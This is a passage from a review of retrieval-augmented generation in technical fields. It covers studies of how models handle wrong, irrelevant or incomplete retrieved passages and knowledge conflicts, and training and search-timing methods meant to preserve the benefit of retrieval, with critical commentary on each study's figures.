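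- *Following a wrong passage.* A model has learned the new value. The search returns a 2016 paper that gives 0.8751, and the model uses that number. The passage has spoiled a right answer, which raises the break rate.
- *Ignoring a right passage.* A model trained mostly on older texts has learned 0.875. The search returns the 2022 recommendation, but the model still answers 0.875. The passage has failed to correct a wrong answer, which lowers the fix rate.

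Making a model less likely to accept wrong passages can easily make it more likely to ignore right ones, and vice versa. As Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, a right answer may come from the passage or from memory, so ordinary accuracy scores don't show which the model relied on. Researchers therefore have to control what the passage contains and find out what the model answers without it.

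### Documents with errors in them

Yang, Ma and Du (2026) tested this in *RAGStress* with questions from MMLU, a broad academic test. They turned all 14,042 questions into short reference documents that state the correct option. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, then wrote 12 damaged versions of each document, covering four kinds of damage at three levels of severity. Five models answered 700 of the questions under 15 conditions. The search returned five documents for each question, except in the closed-book condition. The prompt did not warn the models about errors. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three levels of severity.

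| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Off-topic sentences added | Digits altered | Contradicting answer added | Wrong answer substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 92.2% | 51.0% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 96.2% | 89.2% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 95.2% | 65.0% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 92.5% | 42.1% | 29.9% |
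| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3% | 98.6% | 94.0% | 88.6% | 31.7% | 27.2% |

Correct documents raised every model's score to between 98.6% and 100%, but these documents practically gave the answer. Contradictory or substituted answers lowered scores by 10 to 71 points from that level. These drops combine the loss of the correct document's help with the harm done by the false claim. Llama's 71-point drop is mostly lost help, since its score fell only 15 points below its closed-book level.

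Comparing with the closed-book score, which a model gets without documents, isolates the harm better. When the document gave only the wrong answer, Qwen3-32B lost at least 64% of the answers it would have got right without the document, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost at least 5%. Opus scored above its closed-book level when a contradicting answer was added, because those documents still contained the right answer.

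Of the two, Qwen scored 4.5 points higher closed-book but 45 points lower when the documents were wrong, so knowing more did not make it better at rejecting false claims. Five models are too few to establish how the two abilities relate in general, and the closed-book scores may be unreliable. The scoring program took the first letter from A to D in each reply as the answer, which could misread a reply that began with a sentence, and Opus 4.6 surprisingly scored 8 points below the older Sonnet 4. The model that wrote the errors came from the same company as Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4, but this can't by itself explain Opus's resistance to the errors, because Sonnet 4 still fell to 52.2%.

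When the wrong answer replaced the right one, it made little difference how blatant the error was. Moderately assertive contradictions lowered scores most for four of the five models. Sonnet 4 scored 41.1% with those, against 55.7% with hedged contradictions and 56.1% with bold ones. A language model assigned the severity levels and nobody checked them, so the pattern may reflect how that model wrote the documents.

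Yang, Ma and Du also let the search return any version of a document. About 79% of the retrieved documents were damaged, but accuracy stayed between 74.7% and 95.0%. Half of the damaged versions, those with altered digits or off-topic sentences, still named the right option, so the mixture was milder than the 79% figure suggests.

Altered digits look nearly harmless in the table for the same reason. A model could pick the correct letter without using the number. An engineer who asks for a laminate's strength needs the number, and there would be no answer choices to fall back on if a document gave 1137 ksi instead of 113.7.

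### A single false sentence

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested newer models with much less text. Each of 450 questions asked for a fact, such as a film's director, and came with one sentence that gave a false answer. In another version, the model answered first and was then shown the false sentence as a new source that contradicted its answer. For 100 questions, the prompt told the model either to use only the document or to use its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

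| Model | False sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |

The instruction had a larger effect than anything else in the study. The three closed models evidently follow the document by default, but a single line in the prompt can reverse this.

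The models correctly recalled only 40% to 62% of these facts, so on many questions they had no right answer to lose. But they often abandoned the right answers they did have. When the prompt merely reminded the model of its earlier answer, GPT-5.5 abandoned 98% of its right answers and Llama 4 Maverick 57%. Once a model had given its answer in an earlier turn, it was less likely to switch on better-known facts. GPT-5.5 then switched on 94.6% of the most obscure facts and 71.0% of the best-known ones.

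Earlier studies reached opposite conclusions. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept the answer they had learned in training about 47% of the time, while Jian Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed the passage about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the passages. Longpre's team swapped one name in a text whose other details still fitted the original name, which may have given the change away, while Xie's team used fluent passages written around the false claim. The new experiment didn't test this explanation, because it used only one style of false sentence.

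Claude Opus 4.6 rejected far more false claims about academic subjects than these models did about films. This may be partly because the models differ, and partly because a model can sometimes check an academic claim by working the problem out, but can't derive who directed a film. It probably can't derive a strength value from a single test report either.

### Prior dominance

The name "prior dominance" refers to a model keeping its trained answer when the passage gives another. In June 2026, Barak Or (2026), in *Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems*, tried to measure it with probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. The measure starts from the model's average uncertainty about the correct answer, whose tokens are *y*₁ to *y*ₖ:

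S = −(1/*k*) Σᵢ log P(*y*ᵢ)

Normalised context utilisation is the share of that uncertainty that a correct passage removes, (S_without − S_with) / S_without, limited to the range from 0 to 1. If a passage raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.2 to 0.9, S falls from 1.61 to 0.11 and the score is 0.93. Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion weights averaged 0.86 to 0.87, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini averaged 0.78. GPT-4o mini often gave the correct answer a high probability without the passage, so S_without was small and the ratio was unstable.

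A program created conflicts by replacing the right answer in each passage with an invented name. The test used 1,000 questions from each of three public question sets.

| Model | Knew the answer without a passage | Original answer survived the false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 53.6% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51.9% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.9% | 42.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.0% | 47.1% |

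The paper concludes that larger and commercial models override their documents more often. But an original answer counts as having survived if its average probability merely stays above 5% per token, so a model could strongly favour the invented name and still count as having overridden the passage. The larger models also already knew more answers. If every surviving answer was one the model already knew, the survival rates become 65%, 64%, 76% and 76% of known answers, which still suggests some effect of size, but a smaller one.

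This is a small study by one author, with four models from 2024 and answers of at most five tokens. It compares only one commercial model with the rest, so it can't show what caused the difference. As Or acknowledges, a strong model may also recognise an invented name as a forgery. The much newer models followed false sentences 85% to 99% of the time, so larger models are unlikely to ignore documents in general.

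A different test gives better evidence that model size has an effect. In *Pitfalls of Scale*, Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) told models to assume altered constants, such as a π of 500 or a speed of light of 230 million metres per second, and then asked questions that depend on them. Larger models used the memorised value more often and declined to answer less often. Some questions, such as one about the Earth's surface area, never mentioned the constant. This suggests that a model might also quote the proton's new radius from a passage and then use the old one in a later step.

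### Losing the use of documents after domain training

The most direct warning about combining retrieval with continued pre-training comes from chip design, where engineers use dozens of specialised programs, each with its own commands and manuals. In *ChipLingo*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on material that included more than 200,000 pages of documentation and questions generated from it, then fine-tuned it on about 40,000 questions with answers.

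The team tested the model at each stage on short-answer questions about the tools, with no passages, with correct passages and with irrelevant ones. Another language model judged the answers. The last column below is the score with correct passages minus the score with irrelevant ones, which shows how much the content of the passages affected the score.

| Stage | No passages | Correct passages | Irrelevant passages | Value of correct content |
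|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before domain training | 24.5% | 31.8% | 23.1% | +8.7 points |
| After continued pre-training | 48.2% | 42.7% | 43.0% | −0.3 points |
| After supervised fine-tuning as well | 52.1% | 48.3% | 47.5% | +0.8 points |

Correct passages raised the model's score by 7.3 points before domain training but lowered it by 5.5 points afterwards. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the trained model relying on its own knowledge and ignoring the passages. But if the model had only ignored them, its score would have stayed at 48.2%. Instead, it fell by about the same amount whether the passages were correct or irrelevant. The trained model seems to have been disrupted by the extra text while using almost none of its content.

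Next-token training may be one cause, since Padmanabhan and colleagues found that it weakens skills from post-training, and these include reading a passage and answering from it. Two other explanations concern fine-tuning. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites a finding by Sachin Goyal and colleagues that training on answers a model already knows strengthens its reliance on memory. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that few examples in common instruction collections depend on supplied text, so models learn to give that text less weight. Neither fine-tuning explanation accounts for the whole loss in chip design, because the loss appeared before fine-tuning began.

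The evidence comes from a company's tests on its own unreleased questions, without error margins. The untrained model scored 24.5% in this experiment and 26.9% elsewhere in the same paper, a discrepancy nearly half the size of the reported loss. The untrained model also got only 31.8% right with passages that supposedly contained the answer, which raises doubts about how many did.

AstroSage 8B and the Llama 3 8B model trained with EntiGraph both still gained from documents, so the loss is not inevitable. MEDITRON also gained, but much less than a general model of similar size.

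In the chip results, domain training still helped when the passages were correct, with the trained model scoring 11 points higher than the untrained one. But adding a search system would have lowered the trained model's scores, even though retrieval had helped the original model. A team therefore needs to repeat the open-book test after training, with irrelevant passages as a control. Li and colleagues restored the benefit of retrieval by also training on questions with retrieved passages.

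That kind of training can push a model towards the opposite error. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion weights on questions in health, economics, law and psychology, always with eight documents in the context. The more of those documents came from the question's field, the better the models later used supporting documents, but the worse they did with no documents and the more often they followed misleading ones. The researchers' explanation is that a model stores less knowledge in its weights when the training context already supplies it.

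### What the right behaviour would be

A model should follow whichever is more likely to be right on the question at hand. Suppose its own answer is right with probability *m*, the passage is right with probability *s*, and their errors are independent. The probability that only the passage is right is *s*(1 − *m*), and the probability that only the model is right is *m*(1 − *s*). When the two disagree, the passage is therefore more likely to be right exactly when *s* > *m*.

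When a passage contradicts what a model learned, the better response can be to keep the model's answer or to accept the passage, depending on how reliable each is. For the torque on an electric dipole, a capable model might be 99% reliable and a page of forum notes 90%. If they disagree, the odds favour the model's answer by 0.099 to 0.009, or 11 to 1. For a drug dose, the model might be 70% reliable and the current official label 98%, so the odds favour the label by 0.294 to 0.014, or 21 to 1. These probabilities are only illustrative.

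With clinical guidance, a model should often trust the newer document. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced lower doses of the sleeping drug zolpidem because some patients still had enough of it in their blood the next morning to impair driving (FDA, *Risk of next-morning impairment after use of insomnia drugs*). For women taking the common immediate-release tablets, the dose fell from 10 mg to 5 mg (AASM, *FDA recommends lower dose for common sleeping pills that treat insomnia*). Texts written before 2013 still give the old dose, and a model may have trained on many of them.

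Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, examined 1,535 medical questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. The verdict had changed on 512 of them. Eight models answering closed-book gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time, and the two with continued pre-training on biomedical papers gave it 37% of the time. Guessing among the three possible verdicts would produce the outdated one about a third of the time, so these results are stronger evidence that the models' knowledge was poor than that they remembered old verdicts.

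Models may resist new information about the facts that most need updating. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), based on a conference keynote, reports that a fact's tendency to change over time was the strongest sign that a contradictory passage would fail to change a model's answer. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect, but tested facts that rarely change, such as who directed a film.

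Accepted values in physics can change too. CODATA's lists of 2002, 2006, 2010 and 2014 all put the proton's radius near 0.875 femtometres, so papers from those years would have given a model strong evidence for a value that CODATA later dropped. A passage's date is often the best clue to its reliability, but a retrieval system can lose the date when it splits a document into chunks.

Sometimes a model should report the disagreement. The Particle Data Group notes that some tension remains between measurements of the proton's radius, and CODATA left electron-scattering data out of its 2022 value because experts disagree about how to analyse them. Medical guidelines can also conflict, and *ARCagent* (2026) proposes a register of known conflicts so that an answer can attribute each position to its source. Multiple-choice tests give no credit for such an answer. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment,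 a quarter of DeepSeek V3's replies after it had committed to an answer gave neither the trained answer nor the false one, and the main statistical analysis excluded them.

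## How can a system keep the benefit of retrieval and avoid the harm?

Searching only when the model lacks a fact, discarding passages that don't help, and training the model on examples that include useless passages have each raised scores in controlled tests. None of these methods can supply a document that the collection lacks. In science and computer science, the most carefully tested training method only brought a small model back to the score it had without retrieval.

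### Searching when the model is unsure

An ordinary system searches once, before the model starts to reason, and has only the wording of the question to go on. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it reaches the step that needs a particular fact. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When to Retrieve During Reasoning*, describe a system that searches at that step instead:

1. A small classifier divides the model's reasoning into steps as the model writes it. A step is one complete inference, about 127 tokens long on average.
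2. After each step, the system calculates an uncertainty score, 0.40*V* + 0.35*E* + 0.25*C*. *V* is high when the model, asked to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, gives a low number. *E* is high when the collection has sparse or ambiguous coverage of the names in the step. *C* is high when three alternative continuations of the reasoning disagree.
3. A small network takes the score, the question, the reasoning so far and the record of earlier searches, and decides whether to search. The researchers trained it with a reward for good answers and a penalty for each search and each delay.
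4. If it decides to search, a second network writes a query for the missing fact. The system fetches five passages and keeps only the sentences that bear on the query.
5. The model pauses at the end of its step, receives those sentences, and continues.

One test question requires three facts: the year the Berlin Wall fell, that year's Best Picture winner and the film's director. The model generated 1989 with little uncertainty, so the system did not search. Uncertainty rose when the model generated *Driving Miss Daisy*, so the system searched, then searched again for the director.

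The main test ran a 32-billion-weight reasoning model on MuSiQue, whose questions combine two to four facts from Wikipedia. F1 here measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer.

| Method | F1 | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 48.7 | 0 |
| One search before reasoning | 59.4 | 1.0 |
| Same system, searching at random points | 62.7 | 1.8 |
| Search after every sentence (IRCoT) | 65.4 | 3.4 |
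| Model trained to call a search engine (Search-R1) | 66.8 | 2.4 |
| Search timed by uncertainty | 71.2 | 1.8 |

The system scored 8.5 points lower when it made the same number of searches at random times, so timing produced most of its 11.8-point advantage over a single search. Its lead over searching after every sentence grew from 3.2 points on questions that required two facts to 8.4 points on questions that required four.

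Guo and colleagues also examined 847 questions that the system got wrong, and they give three causes:

- In 43% of them, the collection lacked the information, so the search could only add noise.
- In 31%, the system searched while the model was still exploring ways to approach the question, and the passages committed it to one hypothesis too early.
- In 26%, the query was poor, often because a name was ambiguous, such as Washington the person and Washington the state.

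These shares are rough. The researchers do not explain how they assigned a cause to each failure, and elsewhere they attribute 18% of failures to passages that contradicted sound reasoning, which is consistent with these shares only if the categories overlap. The 31% still matters because it concerns harm from searching too early, which better passages would not necessarily prevent. A rule that blocked searches until the model had settled on an approach might help, but the researchers did not test one.

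The system also has a weakness in technical work, because it searches when the model is uncertain, and a model can be confident but wrong. A model that learned the old value of the proton's radius from hundreds of papers would probably report high confidence and give the same value in all three continuations, so two of the three signals would stay low.

### Searching for each part of a problem

Another approach is to plan the searches in advance. In *RAISE* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the model first splits a problem into sub-questions and drafts a search query for each. It then rewrites each query to include the reasoning that the sub-question calls for, and uses it to search Wikipedia. A similarity threshold removes weak matches. The model answers the sub-questions in order, with access to its earlier answers, and combines them. For the aircraft designer's question about laminates,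 such a system could look up the satin's strength limit, the tape's limit and the effect of crimp separately, instead of having to find all three in one search.

On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, Mistral Small 3.1, a general model with 24 billion weights, scored 42.4% without retrieval, 46.0% with ordinary retrieval and 51.0% with RAISE. The set has only 198 questions, so RAISE got 17 more right than the model alone and nine more than the best rival method. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary retrieval lowered the score on college chemistry from 49.5% to 43.0%. RAISE scored 51.0%, only 1.5 points above the model without retrieval, so its main benefit there was avoiding the harm from ordinary retrieval.

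Oh and colleagues report that RAISE achieves an average relative improvement of 13% over the best rival on each test. The largest gain, 33%, is a rise from 7.5% to 10.1% on the hardest science questions of SuperGPQA. These questions usually have about ten options, so the final score is close to guessing. A version of RAISE that skipped splitting the problem did worse than the full method. The method therefore depends on the model's plan, and a small model that splits a problem badly will search for the wrong things.

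A system can also get knowledge from another model. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ChemAU*, have a general model write out its reasoning on a chemistry problem, then check the steps in order. When a step looks doubtful, a small chemistry model supplies the relevant fact, and the general model rewrites its reasoning from that point.

In one example, a problem asks how many moles are in 80 grams of yellow prussiate of potash. The general model identifies the compound as potassium ferricyanide, K₃[Fe(CN)₆], and gets 0.243. Its arithmetic after that first step is correct, but the compound is actually potassium ferrocyanide, K₄[Fe(CN)₆], so the answer is about 0.217.

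The method for detecting doubt allows for the position of a step. Chemical names grow more probable as a model repeats them. The wrong name in this example rose from 0.72 at its first appearance to 1.0 by the third step, so an early mistake looks more certain the longer the reasoning continues. The uncertainty of a step is therefore −log *p* for its least probable token, plus 0.08 for every step that follows, and the system consults the chemistry model when the total exceeds 1.5. In the last step, this happens when the least probable token falls below 22%. In the first of ten steps, it happens below 46%. (Liu and colleagues print the constants as −0.08 and −1.5, which match their description only with log *p* in place of −log *p*.)

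On the chemistry questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama 3 8B scored 27.4% alone, about 31.0% with ordinary retrieval and 53.6% with ChemAU. The researchers write that retrieval did worse than the general model alone, but these figures contradict that. When they removed the chemistry model and asked the general model to reconsider its doubtful steps, accuracy fell by up to about 15 points.

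These gains are surprisingly large for a chemistry model with 1.5 billion weights that scored only 11.3% on the same questions by itself. The method may work because recalling a compound's formula is much easier than solving the problem. But Liu and colleagues describe the model's training data only as a chemistry knowledge set they built, so some of it may overlap with the test questions. The method also requires the probability of every token, which limits it to open-weight models.

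### How repeated search beat ideal evidence

Models have even scored higher when searching step by step than when given all the correct evidence at once. Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, tested 11 models on 1,186 chemistry questions that require one to four linked facts. In the ideal-evidence condition, the model received exactly the question's source paragraphs, at most about 750 tokens. In the repeated-search condition, it could search up to five times. After each search it read ten passages, wrote a partial answer, and either searched again or finished.

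Average accuracy was 37.2% closed-book, 69.1% with ideal evidence and 80.9% with repeated search. GPT-4o had the largest gain from repeated search over ideal evidence, at 25.6 points. This gain is surprising because no search can find better evidence than the right paragraphs, but an extra experiment on three models explains most of it.

| Model | Closed-book | Ideal evidence | Ideal evidence, told to reason step by step | Repeated search |
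|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 56.3% | 78.1% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.5% | 68.1% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning mode | 39.8% | 73.3% | 83.2% | 86.1% |

Given the ideal evidence, GPT-4o wrote an average of ten tokens, little more than the answer, whereas repeated search made it write a partial answer at every stage. When the researchers gave it the ideal evidence and told it to reason step by step, its score rose by 21.8 points and its gap to repeated search shrank to 3.9. Most of the original 25.6-point gap therefore came from written reasoning. Even Claude's reasoning mode wrote too little reasoning with the ideal evidence, producing only 715 tokens compared with 1,777 without documents. It gained about ten points when told to work through that evidence in steps.

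Repeated search still leads by 3 to 4 points on all three models. Astaraki and colleagues attribute this to staging, which lets the model fit each search to what it has just learned and concentrate on a few passages at a time. The extra text is another possible cause. By its last search, the system had about 18 passages in its context, and some may have confirmed or explained facts that the original paragraphs mentioned only briefly. "Ideal" evidence was the minimum the question required, which is not necessarily the most helpful to a reader. Giving a model the same 18 passages at once, with instructions to reason, would help separate the two explanations.

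With repeated search, the break rate averaged 6.7% across the 11 models, ranging from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a break rate of 3.4%, and its accuracy rose from 40.0% to 87.7%. Its fix rate was therefore about 82% and its break-even accuracy about 96%, twice the 48% of the small Gemma model in the medical test. The conditions were favourable because the collection contained the source of every question, but the comparison shows how much a capable model can gain when it can search the right collection repeatedly.

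With repeated search, GPT-4o wrote about 450 tokens per question instead of ten, and the models that write long reasoning used several thousand. A model can also get questions wrong with repeated search that it would have answered correctly if given the ideal evidence. Mistral Large solved 13.8% of the questions only with repeated search but lost about 11% this way, for a net gain of 2.7 points.

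### Checking whether the passages are enough

A relevance filter, like the one that helped weaker models in the medical tests, judges passages one at a time. For a problem with several steps, a system also needs to know whether the remaining passages together contain everything needed for a definite answer. Three relevant passages about the satin laminate are not sufficient if none gives the tape's strength. Hailey Joren and colleagues introduced "sufficient context" as a test for retrieval systems in 2024. They found that strong models of the time often answered wrongly instead of declining when the context was insufficient.

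Astaraki and colleagues provide figures on why sufficiency matters. For questions a model could not answer closed-book, they measured coverage, the share of required facts that left some trace in the retrieved text or the model's partial answers. They also measured support, the share of sentences in those partial answers that a retrieved passage backed up. The table gives average accuracy.

| Support for the model's partial answers | Under 80% of required facts covered | 80% or more covered |
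|---|---|---|
| Under 40% | 30.6% | 66.7% |
| 40% to 60% | 50.6% | 78.1% |
| 60% or more | 66.5% | 85.9% |

At every level of support, accuracy was 19 to 36 points higher when coverage was better. Harder questions may have both lower coverage and lower accuracy, so the table doesn't prove that coverage alone caused the difference.

Coverage is hard to check in practice because the researchers had a list of the facts each question required, while a working system has to ask a model to write one. Astaraki and colleagues describe one such system, FAIR-RAG, which breaks a question into the findings it needs, looks for gaps in the evidence, and searches again until the set seems complete. The check can miss facts that the model leaves off the list. For example, a model that doesn't know that a fabric has about half its fibres along the load would not list that fact.

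Models also misjudge when to stop searching. Accuracy averaged 61.5% when they stopped too early, 74.2% when they stopped at about the right time and 73.2% when they went on longer than necessary, so unnecessary searches mostly wasted time and money. GPT-5 stopped too early more often than the other models on questions it could answer closed-book. On 31.8% of the multi-step questions in this group, it stopped after the compulsory first search with evidence still missing, although its instructions called for verification.

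Searching more can also do harm. In 11% to 24% of questions, depending on the model, the search kept returning to a chemically similar but wrong family of compounds. Accuracy was 30.9% on those questions and 84.8% on the others. A sufficiency check could make this worse if it accepts look-alike passages as evidence.

A model can answer wrongly even when the retrieved passages are sufficient. In 87.3% of the wrong answers, the correct entity appeared somewhere in the retrieved text, but the model chose another entity, described the correct one vaguely or merged it with something else. Some of these models may have lacked the facts that link the question to that entity, so the figure may overstate how often misreading alone caused the error.

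Placing retrieved passages in the model's reasoning instead of the prompt can help the model judge them. In *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested this placement on the theory that a reasoning model checks its own reasoning for errors. On four sets of factual questions, the average F1 of Qwen3-14B was 30.9 without passages, 36.3 with them in the prompt and 41.3 with them in its reasoning. On one type of question, putting passages in the prompt lowered the score from 49.0 to 39.9, while putting them in the reasoning raised it to 56.6.

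Part of this gain came from the instruction that accompanied the passages. When the researchers put only the instruction into the reasoning and left the passages in the prompt, the same model scored 40.2. The instruction's effect varied between models, and it slightly lowered Qwen3-32B's score. The whole method added only 1.2 points for a model that had learned to reason by imitating a larger one. The method requires no training, but the operator must be able to write into the model's reasoning.

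### Training a model to read selectively

RAFT, which Tianjun Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a model to answer open-book questions in one field. Each example contains a question, a set of documents and an answer written by GPT-4. Most examples include the passage needed to answer the question, mixed with distractors, but some contain only distractors. The model thus practises both finding the useful passage and answering without one.

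Later work shows why the examples without a gold passage are important. *TriageRAG* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) starts from SimRAG, a successor to RAFT in which the model writes its own training questions from the field's documents. SimRAG keeps a question only if a search for it returns the passage it came from. This filter removes bad questions, but it also removes every example in which the search failed.

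TriageRAG keeps those examples. The model answers each of its own questions four times without passages and four times with the five that a search returns. The system then sorts the questions:

- *Known*: the model is right at least three times out of four without passages.
- *Solved*: it needs the passages and uses them correctly.
- *Context failure*: the evidence is in the passages, but the model still fails.
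- *Retrieval failure*: the model doesn't know the answer, and the search did not find the evidence.

Supervised fine-tuning then concentrates on the failures. For a context failure, the model learns to give the right answer from the passages. For a retrieval failure, it learns to give the right answer even though the passages are useless. The published target mix is 60% context failures, 20% retrieval failures and 20% examples from the other two groups.

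Varshney and Yadav tested the method on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with 11 sets of multiple-choice and yes/no questions. The table shows average accuracy. Every row except the first uses five retrieved passages.

| Model | Medicine | Science | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, closed-book | 52.3% | 87.4% | 68.0% |
| Untrained, with passages | 61.6% | 85.3% | 63.6% |
| SimRAG | 63.7% | 85.7% | 61.8% |
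| Random choice of self-written questions | 64.1% | 87.5% | 67.6% |
| TriageRAG | 64.8% | 87.6% | 68.2% |
| TriageRAG, gold passage added to every retrieval failure | 63.7% | 84.3% | 61.9% |

Five passages raised the untrained model's score by 9.3 points in medicine but lowered it by 2.1 in science and 4.4 in computer science. The medical gain came almost entirely from two tests about the findings of research papers, PubMedQA and BioASQ. On the other four medical tests, the average gain was about one point.

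TriageRAG raised the medical score by another 3.2 points. In science and computer science, it recovered the points lost to retrieval and finished 0.2 points above the untrained model's closed-book score, which is no real difference. A model that had only learned to ignore the retrieved passages in those two fields could have produced the same result, so the experiment doesn't show that retrieval had become useful there.

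The last row shows what caused the improvement. When the researchers put the gold passage back into the retrieval-failure examples, the gains in science and computer science disappeared. A model trained only on passages that contain the answer learns to rely on whatever the search returns. Across the three fields, mixtures in which at least 10% of examples lacked the evidence all scored close to or above the closed-book model. Careful sorting of the questions mattered much less. Choosing them at random worked nearly as well for the 4-billion-weight model, though sorting added 2.3 points in computer science for an 8-billion-weight model.

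In medicine, training the retriever on the same failures made results worse. The source passage appeared in the top five for 34% of questions, down from 48%, and accuracy fell by 5.7 points. Many of the self-written questions were not specific to one passage, so training on them taught the retriever false distinctions between passages.

Another reason to be wary of the retrieval-failure examples is that they train a model to state answers that it usually could not give and that the passages don't support. Varshney and Yadav cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts encourages models to make things up, and they acknowledge that their method teaches the model to answer instead of declining. Their tests would not detect this harm because they give no credit for declining. Replacing the target answer with a statement that the passages are insufficient would be safer for a firm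 that needs a source for every number, but it would probably lower scores on such tests.

### Rewarding the model for finding the useful source

Lee and colleagues, whose NoisyBench measured how much irrelevant text disturbs reasoning models, also tried four ways of making the models more resistant: better prompts, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with each of two rewards. One reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. The other added credit for identifying the useful source. For this credit, the model had to copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked part of its reasoning, which a judge model compared with the correct reference.

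An outcome reward gives the same credit for a lucky guess as for a right answer drawn from the evidence. When an answer is wrong, the reward doesn't show whether the model lacked knowledge or was confused by a distractor. The additional reward credits the search for evidence itself. The table shows the harmonic mean of the scores on the 11 tests with hard negatives.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | Qwen3-30B |
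|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for the answer only | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Reward for the answer and the source | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

Each model scored about two points higher with the source reward than with the answer-only reward. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself. For the largest, the answer-only reward did almost nothing, and the total gain was 2.8 points. The effect also varied by task. On GPQA with hard negatives, Qwen3-4B rose from 20.8 to 36.8 with the source reward and to 29.5 with the answer-only reward. On MuSiQue, the source reward did slightly worse than the answer-only reward, at 20.5 against 22.4.

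Random documents improve Qwen3-4B's average score by about 25%. The paper's figure of 55% is an error, because it uses an average of 55.5 when the 11 scores in that row average 44.6.

Supervised fine-tuning made two of the three models much worse, which Lee and colleagues attribute to catastrophic forgetting. TriageRAG used supervised fine-tuning successfully, but it mixed in general examples to preserve older skills, adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and faced narrower tests, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a team should test general abilities as well as domain questions after supervised fine-tuning.

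The source reward requires training questions whose source is known. A firm can create them by having a model write questions from each passage in its own files, as TriageRAG does, but these are easier to match to their source than questions an engineer would write.

### Combining selective reading with continued pre-training

Selective reading matters most after continued pre-training, because the chip-design experiment found that a model can gain domain knowledge and lose almost all the benefit of correct passages. The remedy that Li and colleagues adopted was a third stage of training, after continued pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. Each example contains a question, some retrieved passages and the right answer, and the passages come in three kinds:

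- correct passages, which teach the model to use the evidence;
- irrelevant passages, which teach it to fall back on what it knows;
- incomplete passages, which teach it to combine the two.

The designer's problem is closest to the case of incomplete passages, because the specification gives a strength limit but not the principle about crimp. RAFT and TriageRAG mostly separate passages that contain the evidence from those that don't, but in a technical problem, part of the evidence is often in the documents and part in the model's weights.

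Li and colleagues report that this stage reduced the loss of reading ability. The finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.7% on their chip-design benchmark, but that score reflects the whole pipeline, so it doesn't measure what the three kinds of passage contributed. Li and colleagues also give no evidence that all three kinds are necessary.

The evidence for combining continued pre-training with retrieval is limited. When both methods used the same articles, adding EntiGraph training to retrieval gained only 2.25 points. The combination should help more when the weights and the documents hold different knowledge, such as general principles of composites in the weights and the test report for one fabric in the documents, but none of these studies tested this directly. Varshney and Yadav did no continued pre-training on raw text, and Astaraki and colleagues did not test a model with domain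 training. Uzunoglu and colleagues also found that models trained on more relevant documents answered worse when given none, so training a model to use retrieved documents may undo part of what it learned in continued pre-training.

A team that uses a closed commercial model usually can't apply most of the training methods. It can still change when the system searches, which passages the system discards and whether the model must reason through the evidence in writing. Requiring written reasoning is the easiest of these to try, and in the chemistry study it produced more than 20 of GPT-4o's 25.6 points.

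## What does the choice mean for reliability in a technical field?

Retrieval makes it easier than continued pre-training does to show where a strength value came from and to remove a retracted report. People responsible for a technical system may need to do both, however well it scores on tests. The advantage is smaller in practice than in principle, because models often cite sources that don't support their claims and searches often return outdated documents.

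### Tracing an answer to its source

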